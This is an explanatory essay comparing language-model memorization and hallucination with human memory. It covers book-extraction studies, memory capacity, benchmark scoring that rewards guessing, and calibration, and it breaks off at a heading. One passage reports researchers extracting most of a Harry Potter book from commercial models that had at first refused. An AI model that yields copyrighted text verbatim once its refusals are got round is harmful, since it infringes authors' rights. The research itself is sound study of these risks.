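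The usual test of memorization follows Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave a model the beginning of each of a set of passages from its training data, always chose the most likely next token, and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in their data, which included computer code, but would be nearer 37 in ordinary English.

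GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training data by this test. An earlier search of GPT-2 had found only 600 memorized examples in 40 gigabytes of text. Carlini and colleagues also found that larger models memorized more. In a sample that deliberately included extra repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share reproduced. Passages were also easier to extract when they occurred more often in training or when the model was given a longer lead-in. The largest model reproduced 33% of the sample with 50 tokens of lead-in and 65% with 450. GPT-J is now more than five years old, so the 1% figure is no guide to current models, but later studies still use versions of the same test.

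The length of the match matters because a good model can complete many short passages it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. With continuations of ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to overlap with the training data.

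Cooper and colleagues also tested literal parroting by putting a passage in the prompt and telling a chat version of OLMo to repeat it. The model repeated new passages as reliably as passages from its training data. It was copying from the prompt, so the result is not evidence of what its weights hold.

### How much the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to find how much a language model can store. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. As the researchers added strings, the models stored more, until the amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight).

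If larger models store as much information per parameter as the ones Morris and colleagues tested, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text compresses well, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but no plausible compression would let such a model keep most of its training text word for word. When trained on real text, the models they tested stored specific passages until they ran out of room, then relied more on patterns that many passages share.

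Morris and colleagues also doubt that extraction proves memorization, because a model that can add may give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. When the researchers removed duplicates from the training data and made the dataset large enough, their models completed training passages hardly more often than new ones. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that some of the new passages may have been near-copies of training text, and that a negative result from one procedure does not discredit another that is carefully calibrated.

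Both may be right about the cases they studied. An average over text without duplicates is weak evidence about a famous novel that appears on the internet many times, in full and in quotation. The clearest examples of copying come from such books.

### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. About every ten characters in each book, they calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. This is a demanding test because the probabilities multiply. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted any probability above 0.1% as extraction. As a check, they ran the test on books published after the models' training, and found nothing above the threshold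 except copyright notices and well-known quotations.

Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For 43% of the Harry Potter book, it had at least an even chance of continuing a passage exactly, and it produced almost the whole book when given the first few words. The researchers could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta over its use of his books. The model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages across the full collection of nearly 200,000 books from which the sample came, so a very low average doesn't rule out a nearly complete copy of a particular book.

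Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found long stretches of books in commercial models too. In single runs in 2025, they recovered these proportions of the same Harry Potter book, nearly word for word:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

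The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused such requests at first, and an ordinary user would probably have got much less from them. Harry Potter was an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most of their runs recovered 10% or less.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported higher figures for more books. They said modified versions of three commercial models had reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues that this number is unsound because it counts any run of five matching words, pooled over a hundred outputs for each excerpt, and because the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. A model could easily produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having memorized it.

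Liu and colleagues' breakdown partly supports this objection. In their larger set of tests, 77% of the words they counted as memorized were in runs of five to nine words, and less than 6% were in runs of 50 or more. But Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine, and the longest is about 460 words. For one model, runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, by Liu and colleagues' count.

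A model can also memorize text that nobody could extract in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* and from a newer book by the same author, which it could not have trained on. For 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, the probabilities were higher than for anything the author wrote in the newer book, which is evidence of memorization. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. This is a little like a person recognising a sentence from a novel without being able to recite it.

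### Better than people at exact wording

Language models often recall exact wording better than people do. After 27 seconds, the students in Jacqueline Sachs's experiment could barely tell whether the form of a sentence had changed, while Llama can reproduce a 300-page novel. Models also learn from far more text. According to Oh and Linzen, an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12, while models like Llama 3 train on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many.

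People can memorize very long texts. Many Muslims know the whole Quran by heart, and at about 77,000 words in Arabic it is roughly as long as the first Harry Potter book. But this usually takes years of deliberate practice, whereas Llama's copy of Harry Potter was a side effect of learning to predict text.

"People misremember too" is an odd reply to the criticism that models copy, because that criticism isn't about poor memory. The reply is more relevant to the criticism that models produce things that were never in their training data.

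### Why pretraining leads to invention

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors first to pretraining and then to the way developers test models.

Birthdays are arbitrary. Nothing else about a person reveals the date, so a model that has not seen it can only guess. To show what follows from this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose we test this judge on an equal mixture of true statements and randomly chosen false ones. If it often fails to tell them apart, the model must be giving a lot of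 probability to false statements, and it will sometimes write them. Roughly, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

after subtracting two corrections. One is the ratio of valid answers to false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures how badly calibrated the model is, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

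Kalai and colleagues next use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays the model has never seen. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she has not caught. So many one-off catches suggest that many species are still to be found. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This assumes that the questions come from the same mix of people as the training data.

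The estimate would hold even if a model perfectly stored every birthday that appears once in its training data, because the number of those birthdays can be used to estimate how many others are missing altogether, and the model can still make errors about the missing ones. In practice, models also tend to store rare text less well than repeated text, which adds errors. They seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears so often.

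None of this means that a language model has to invent things. A program that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless for predicting text. Kalai and colleagues think that a model could avoid hallucination by declining to answer whenever it is unsure. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that no system can avoid it in an open-ended world, because patterns in past examples may not hold in new cases. They disagree partly about what a model should do. Xu wants a model to go beyond stored facts, which means it will sometimes be wrong.

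### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance more often. According to Kalai and colleagues, one obstacle is that the tests developers use to compare models rarely reward it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. A right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. Guessing therefore earns 0.2 points on average, and declining earns none. On 100 such questions, a model that always guesses will score about 20 points more than one that always declines, but it will also make about 80 false statements.

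A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so the model does better to decline. At those odds, any penalty above a quarter of a point is enough. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state how confident the model needs to be before answering. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*.

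| Answer only if more than this confident | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for a 20% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises test scores. Kalai and colleagues offer less evidence that developers end up training models to guess for this reason. Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how accuracy scores can mislead. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. These are 2025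 models, and SimpleQA uses questions that were difficult for an earlier model, so the error rates are much higher than we should expect in everyday use.

Hallucination rates can also combine errors with different causes. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had confidently answered wrongly and reworded them without adding hints. Sometimes a new wording produced the right answer, so the model must already have had the information. Kim and colleagues compare this to a well-known trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

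When no rewording worked, the information was probably missing from the weights or irretrievable. Existing remedies were much less effective against these errors. Kim and colleagues also reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Some published hallucination rates may therefore include hedged answers.

### A signal for familiar names

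In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku either answers a question about a person or declines. They studied how features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, affect one another. Some features make the model likely to say it cannot answer, and these are active by default in conversations with users. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this default refusal.

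For example, if a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar-name features become active, the refusal weakens, and the model answers "basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, those features stay mostly inactive and the model answers that it does not know. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

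The same error can occur without any interference. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Apparently, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, though the model could not supply a correct title. People who confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia make a loosely similar mistake.

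The Batkin experiment is good evidence that this signal can cause a hallucination, because the answer changed when the researchers changed the signal. It does not show how many hallucinations arise this way, or whether other models work similarly. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Do models copy?

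Llama's recitation of Harry Potter is copying by any reasonable definition. But the capacity estimates make it very unlikely that models copy most of their output, and even Llama could not recite most of the books it was trained on. Anyone who claims that a model is copying therefore needs to name the model and the text, and to show a match long enough to rule out chance.

Some false answers may be copies too, since a model can repeat a common misconception from its training data, but others are invented. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. GPT-4o's answer, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", sounds like the title of a dissertation in Kalai's field, so the model had evidently learned what such titles are like and put together a new one. Xu would call this a false generalization,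 in which a model extends a pattern to a case that its training did not cover.

A fabricated reference is therefore evidence against the claim that models copy. It fits Bender's looser sense of parroting, which does not require verbatim repetition, but a sentence that is original and true also fits that sense.

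## People and language models on the same memory tests

Most memory tests consist of material to study and questions to answer, so researchers can give them to language models with few changes. Models' scores range from far above human level to no better than chance. They depend heavily on whether the studied material is still in the model's context when the questions come. If it is, the model can refer back to it, much as a person can in an open-book exam.

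### Repeating and reversing digits

In a digit-span test, people hear a string of digits and repeat it. Most manage about seven. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave the test to six open models from 2024, and all six repeated 50 digits almost perfectly. This is unsurprising because a transformer can copy the digits straight from its context.

The models' advantage shrank when they had to manipulate the digits. People can reverse a string of about five digits. Llama 3.1 70B correctly reversed 15 digits 83% of the time, while Qwen2 7B never did. In another test, letters appear one at a time, and the test-taker has to say whether each matches the letter three places earlier. People get about 75% of these right, and the models scored between 67% and 85%.

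The models did worst on a card-sorting test. Players have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. Healthy adults sort about 77% of the cards correctly. Given the same instructions as people, the six models sorted 12% to 32% correctly. Choosing one of the three rules at random would give about 33%. All the feedback was in the context, so the models failed to use information they had. These are small or old models by current standards. A newer one, Qwen3 8B, reached 53% with some hints about strategy.

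### False recognition

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the word-list test that leads people to falsely remember hearing *sleep*. The model studied 120 words from eight lists, then judged 48 words as old or new. It judged every studied word old, but also 11.4% of the missing theme words, compared with 5.3% of unstudied words in general. Roediger and McDermott's students judged as many as 81% of the missing theme words old.

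Cao and colleagues conclude that language models are susceptible to this kind of false memory. In a 2025 version of their paper, de Langis and colleagues reported that larger models resist it, but the version published in 2026 leaves the test out. The two conclusions are closer than they sound because they rest on different comparisons. GPT-4.1 looks susceptible because it accepted theme words more often than other new words, but it looks resistant when compared with people, who accepted them far more often. Each test had only eight theme words from studied lists, so 11.4% amounts to less than one mistake per test on average.

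Model size doesn't explain the disagreement in any simple way. Cao and colleagues also tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and both rejected every theme word. The amount of material may matter more, since GPT-4.1 made many more false recognitions when another experiment gave it hundreds of facts to study.

The most likely reason for the low error rates is that the list was still in the context. In some trials, GPT-4.1 had to solve arithmetic problems between studying the words and taking the test. Experimenters use this delay to stop people from keeping the list in mind, but for a model it only adds text after the list. GPT-4.1 recognised 100% of the studied words with or without the arithmetic. A person who could look at the list during the test would probably do about as well.

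*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) removes this advantage. It uses an embedding model, which turns each word into a long list of numbers so that words with similar meanings are close together. The model "recognises" a word if it is close enough to the studied ones. When the cut-off was strict enough to reject every unrelated word, the model accepted 58.3% of the missing theme words.

The paper compares this with a human rate of about 55%, which is how often Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down the missing word unprompted. The program instead had to accept or reject the word, which is a recognition test. The students' error rate was higher on recognition, so the close match is partly a coincidence. The experiment still shows that similarity of meaning is enough to produce the error, because nothing in the program corresponds to thinking of *sleep* and later mistaking the thought for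 a word that was heard.

### Overlapping facts and list position

People find it harder to recognise a fact when its parts also appear in other facts. Suppose someone learns that the lawyer is in the park, the lawyer is in the bank and the doctor is in the church. They will usually answer questions about the lawyer, who appears in two facts, more slowly and less accurately than questions about the doctor. Psychologists call this the fan effect, and an item's "fan" is the number of facts it appears in.

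Cao and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-4.1. With 32 facts to study, its accuracy fell from 99.1% when each person and place appeared once to 91.5% when each appeared twice. They then ran a much larger version with 980 facts about made-up objects and places, where each object or place appeared in 1 to 20 facts. Half the test questions were about true facts and half about false combinations of the same names.

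| Facts each item appeared in | True facts accepted | False combinations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 52.5% |

GPT-4.1 kept recognising the true facts but increasingly accepted false ones too. People show part of this pattern. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the fan went from 1 to 4, and people recognised the true facts about as well as before. In a 1977 experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, people also recognised fewer of the true facts.

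GPT-4.1 may have been judging each statement by its overall familiarity. If an object has appeared in 20 facts and a place in 20 others, a statement that joins them resembles a lot of what the model has studied. Some theories of human memory describe recognition this way. In a rival theory, each extra fact about an item weakens its links to the others. That would have made the true facts harder to recognise, which didn't happen in GPT-4.1. Cao and colleagues add that similar behaviour does not show a similar mechanism, since quite different programs can reproduce the same memory effects.

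GPT-4.1 also made more mistakes as the test went on, accepting 13% of false combinations near the start and 65% near the end. By then its context held well over a thousand earlier questions, many of which had wrongly paired the same names. People also get tired and confused during long tests, but the model's recognition of true facts did not decline.

People tend to recall the first and last words of a list best, while GPT-4.1 recognised words equally well at every position in lists of 12. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because the model scored 100%, which could hide an effect of position, and position also matters less to people when they only have to recognise words. Cao and colleagues cite other studies in which models used information less well when it was in the middle of a very long context.

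A clearer difference is that GPT-4.1 remembered meaningless material almost as well as meaningful material. When the researchers replaced the people and places with random strings such as "s3mc01m", its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 96.8%. People remember real words much better than nonsense. The model's recognition got worse as the list grew from 32 facts to 40. Cao and colleagues count this as a similarity to people, although they note elsewhere that the effect of list length nearly disappears in people when experimenters control for delay and attention.

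### Whose word was it?

People sometimes confuse what they imagined with what they heard. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, July 2026) tested whether models confuse their own words with a user's. In some trials, the user gave a pair of related words and the model repeated the second. In others, the user gave one word and the model supplied a related second word. The researchers then asked the model where the second word had come from. They tested six mid-sized open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

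When the question came immediately, every model identified all of its own words correctly, though the word was still in the same short exchange and most models leaned towards answering that a word was theirs. Accuracy on the user's words ranged from about 48% to 100%. Many of those errors began earlier, when a model failed to repeat the word it had been given.

In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about the source of the words. Their accuracy on their own words fell to an average of 47.6%, compared with 66.4% on the user's. Half of these runs included feedback after each answer. In the runs without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 38.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the user's.

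Those last two numbers mostly reflect the models' tendency to answer "the user", rather than an ability to recognise the user's words. A program that gave that answer three-quarters of the time, whatever the question, would score 75% on the user's words and 25% on its own. The models' two scores average about 57%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception and could tell the two sources apart fairly well.

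People show the same bias in similar experiments, more often mistaking an imagined word for one they were given than the reverse, but they score well above chance. Ranjan and colleagues tested no people themselves, and the earlier human studies used different numbers of trials, so the comparison is rough.

The models' failure is stranger than a person's. A person has to infer who wrote what, but the conversation records it, so a model should be able to look it up. The researchers left the context length at their software's default setting, so one possible explanation is that some conversations exceeded it and the early word pairs dropped out. If not, the models had the record and used it badly, as they did in the card-sorting test.

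### Recall from training

Digit span, word lists, overlapping facts and source judgements all test how a model uses its context, whereas hallucinated birthdays and dissertation titles come from its weights. A model that can repeat 50 digits may still invent a birthday, just as someone with an excellent memory for phone numbers may know no history. We can therefore learn little from these tests about the errors people usually mean when they complain that models make things up.

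Kim and colleagues' October 2026 study of reworded questions tests what models have stored in their weights, because the models had no documents to consult. The study calls an error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording of the question produces the right answer. People make the same kind of error when they know the story of Noah but still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If no rewording helps, the study calls the error a "confabulation", a narrower meaning than the medical one.

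About 62% of the errors made by two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, were semantic illusions, and 36% were confabulations. The first figure is probably too high, because a fact counted as "recovered" if the model answered correctly even once, under any wording or setting. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and more attempts can only raise the percentage.

Kim and colleagues then told the models they could say "I don't know". Confabulations fell from 36% of errors to 4%, and admissions of uncertainty accounted for almost all of the difference. Semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%. The drop in confabulations is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models would have admitted ignorance every time, because one admission under any of the tested conditions was again enough to move a question out of the confabulation group.

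People also invent answers when they have to give one. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) had one person answer 212 questions from memory, including some they didn't know the answer to. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, this person wrongly described it as a way of correcting misfolded proteins, using suitable biological terms. One participant can't show how common this is, but the answer is much like one a chatbot might invent. An experiment that makes a model answer every question but lets people skip some would exaggerate the difference between them.

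### Confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. Psychologists judge such warnings on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often someone is right, and sensitivity, which is whether they are more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones. Someone who says "80%" about everything and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence gives no clue about which answers to doubt.

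*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on trivia, reading, logic and other questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Studies since the 1970s have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people.

One of the tests shows this especially well because the researchers knew the true odds from official life tables. A model received a person's sex and current age, guessed their age at death, and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age.

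| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

This resemblance to people may not mean much, because any system whose confidence follows difficulty too loosely will show the same effect, however it works inside. Suppose someone has only a vague sense of how hard a question is and says "70%" almost every time. If they are right on 40% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones, they will be overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones.

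Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. Michael and colleagues point out that people also become less overconfident when they stop to consider why they might be wrong. But they tested no people, so their study cannot show whether people would have done better or worse on the same questions.

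An earlier study, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie's *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2024), asked both people and chatbots to predict American football games, which is not a test of recall. ChatGPT was well calibrated, Google's Bard was somewhat overconfident, and people were slightly underconfident. Neither the people's confidence nor the chatbots' helped much in telling which predictions would turn out right. According to *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the fuller study, the researchers collected data for two years and kept finding overconfidence as companies updated their chatbots.

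The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* similarly summarizes the evidence as showing that people and models are both modestly sensitive to their errors and overconfident. Findings vary a good deal between individual studies. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes some of this conflict to method, since some researchers ask a model how sure it is and others estimate its confidence without asking.

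Even well-calibrated confidence may not come from a model examining its own knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that one model's stated confidence predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. The model seems to be estimating how hard a question is in general, which is useful but different from detecting that it has never learned the answer.

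*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that training models to predict their own accuracy worked on questions similar to those in training. On less familiar questions, the models' confidence tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. Consistency is often a sign of accuracy, but a model can also be consistently wrong, for example by always naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

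In Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test, a model's confidence barely predicted whether it had identified the source correctly. Feedback made Llama 3.3 70B more accurate in the shorter version of the test, but the model became more confident about its wrong answers than its right ones. Anyone who relies on a model's stated confidence therefore needs evidence from the kind of task they are using it for, not just from trivia.

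### A fair test of recall

A fair comparison would give people and models the same exposure, delay and instructions, and the same freedom to decline to answer. It would also have to test what a model has stored in its weights. One way is to invent 60 short biographies, so that neither the people nor the models can already know the facts. Half appear once in the study material and half appear five times.

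| Part of the test | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Read the biographies | Trains on the same text, with the same repetitions |
| Delay | Hand back the pages and return in a week | Trains on unrelated text |
| Questions | 60 about the biographies, 40 about invented people who never appeared | The same, with no biographies in the context |
| Instructions | Answer only if more than 50% sure | The same words |
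| Marking | One point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one, zero for "I don't know" | The same |

Suppose a typical person gets 30 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 60, while the model gets 40 right and 35 wrong and declines 25. The model leads 40 to 30 if only right answers count, but the person leads 20 to 5 if each wrong answer loses a point. The person got 25% of the attempted questions wrong, and the model got 47% wrong.

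The 40 impossible questions help explain such a gap. If most of the model's wrong answers are about people who never appeared, it has trouble recognising that a name is new. If most are about the biographies, it may have learned them poorly or mixed them up. Rewording the questions it missed would show which facts it had stored but failed to produce. Everyone should also rate their confidence in each answer and say whether they remember reading it or are guessing.

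In a second round, people would keep the biographies and the model would have the same text in its context. Experiments often compare people working from memory, as in the first round, with models that have the text in context, which is why the models' scores look superhuman.

An experimenter cannot match every condition of this test for people and models. A model may need to train on a page many times to learn what a person picks up in one reading, so the experimenter can match the number of readings or the amount learned, but usually not both. If the biographies are invented, neither people nor the model will already know the facts, but the model will have trained on far more real biographies than any person has read, which should make its guesses more plausible.

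The delay between study and test is even harder to reproduce for a model, because a model that sits unused for a week forgets nothing. Training it on other text can make it lose some of what it learned, but no particular amount of text corresponds to a week of someone's life. The best option may be to continue this training until the model and the people score equally on a separate set of practice questions, and then compare their mistakes. This method can't show whether people or models forget faster, but it still allows a comparison of what they do once they have forgotten.

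People and models given the same option to decline a question may use it differently. Most people have sat exams that rewarded guessing, and a model's post-training may have rewarded guessing or refusing far more heavily. The test also needs a way to score replies that don't commit to an answer. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 replies in which a model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them.

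Ranjan and colleagues treated each run of a model as a separate participant, but the runs all use the same weights, whereas different people have different memories. Their method is reasonable for measuring how much a model's answers vary, but it is more like testing one person a hundred times and erasing their memory of the earlier tests each time. To draw conclusions about language models in general, the experimenter would need many models with different training, and would have to train each of them on the biographies. Companies that keep their weights private would have to do that training themselves.

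## The argument from human error, premise by premise

Defenders of language models often use findings about human memory to answer critics who treat hallucination as proof that models understand nothing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Critics say that models do not understand, because models confidently state falsehoods.
2. People confidently state falsehoods too.
3. People understand.
4. So confidently stating falsehoods does not show a lack of understanding.

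Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) gave the fullest recent version of this argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego. They answer yes. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and argue that many objections demand more of machines than any individual person could manage, since nobody is an expert in everything. They also argue that slow learning doesn't count against intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

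According to a passage that a commenter quotes on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, hallucination is becoming less common and would not rule out general intelligence anyway. The passage describes people as "prone to false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions, often asserting them confidently". It also suggests that human intelligence may itself be a stochastic parrot, which is a separate claim about how people produce speech.

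Their conclusion is about general intelligence, which is broader than understanding. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, objects that "human-level intelligence" covers a mix of different abilities, so machines may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Similarly, getting someone's birthday wrong is evidence about what a model knows of that person, but little evidence about whether it can follow an argument.

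### Critics who are not complaining about errors

Some critics argue from language models' mistakes, but others would object even to a model that made none. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* holds that language models learn statistical patterns from text rather than meaning from lived experience. Cottrell, commenting on the Leiter Reports philosophy blog post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, writes that the models have no notion of truth and falsity, only of what should come next in a text. If that is right, a model's true statements show no more understanding than its false ones, and human memory lapses are irrelevant to the objection.

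Chen and colleagues can fairly say that they never meant the comparison with human error to answer this charge, since they reply to it separately. For example, they answer critics who say that language models have no model of the world by arguing that having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Whether that ability is enough for meaning depends on what meaning requires, which is disputed.

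It is sometimes hard to separate the complaint that a model lacks understanding from the complaint that it lacks information. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, says that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes have political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model that learns from the opinions never encounters those reasons. Leiter presents this as a limit on what models understand, but law students make the same mistake even though they understand the opinions they read. The argument from human error works well here because it suggests that the model may lack information rather than the ability to understand it.

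### Whether the causes have to match

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, rejects the whole comparison in *Humans versus Machines*. He says people state falsehoods because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. Models have no motives or moods, and in his view they hallucinate because they cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, reason reliably or check their own work. Everything they produce, true or false, comes from the same process of reconstructing which words are likely.

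Marcus doesn't deny that people confidently state falsehoods. A single person who understands and still does this refutes the claim that nothing with understanding would, even if human errors and model errors have different causes. In the same way, a bat refutes the claim that no mammal has wings, even though bats and birds evolved their wings separately. The causes matter more to the further argument that hallucinations are no more worrying than human lapses because they are the same kind of thing.

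Producing truths and falsehoods by the same process probably doesn't set models apart from people, either. The student who wrongly remembers hearing *sleep* is using much the same process that helps her remember *drowsy*. If human memory is reconstructive, most honest mistakes come from the process that usually produces accurate memories.

Marcus has a better point about checking. A witness can correct her story after seeing a photograph that contradicts it, but a chatbot that answers in one pass has no such opportunity. His claim that models never check their work is out of date, though. Many models now reason at length before answering, and a philosopher on Leiter Reports describes them abandoning dead ends or returning to possible mistakes. The philosopher adds that the written reasoning may not faithfully reflect the underlying computation. Even so, a model that finds an error this way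 and changes its answer has checked its work in the sense that matters for accuracy.

The claim that models don't distinguish truth from falsehood also needs some qualification. The familiar-name signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a crude indicator of what the model has learned, though it responds to familiarity rather than truth.

Kalai and colleagues partly support Marcus by showing that training would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. But their analysis does not depend on next-word prediction or on any particular kind of network, so they don't attribute the errors to the process Marcus blames. A model guessing a birthday is in much the same position as a student who has to write down a date she never learned.

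Other researchers disagree about how close the parallel is. *New sources of inaccuracy* traces hallucinations to several layers of technical weakness, beginning with biased or incomplete training data, and says that human misinformation arises differently. But its examples of human misinformation include deliberate falsehoods and conspiracy theories, which are poor comparisons for an honest false memory. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, classify model errors using human cognitive biases and other psychological phenomena, and hope to find remedies in how people deal with similar problems.

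Similar errors in humans and models are weak evidence of a common cause. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they would probably pick up some human mistakes regardless of how they worked internally.

Elisa Freschi, who quoted Chen and colleagues in a comment on Daily Nous, accuses them of equivocating on the word "hallucination", since a model that picks the wrong statistical association isn't hallucinating in the human sense. She is right about the word, but the argument still works if "hallucination" is replaced with "confident falsehood", which describes both cases without assuming anything about their causes.

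### Understanding the thing one gets wrong

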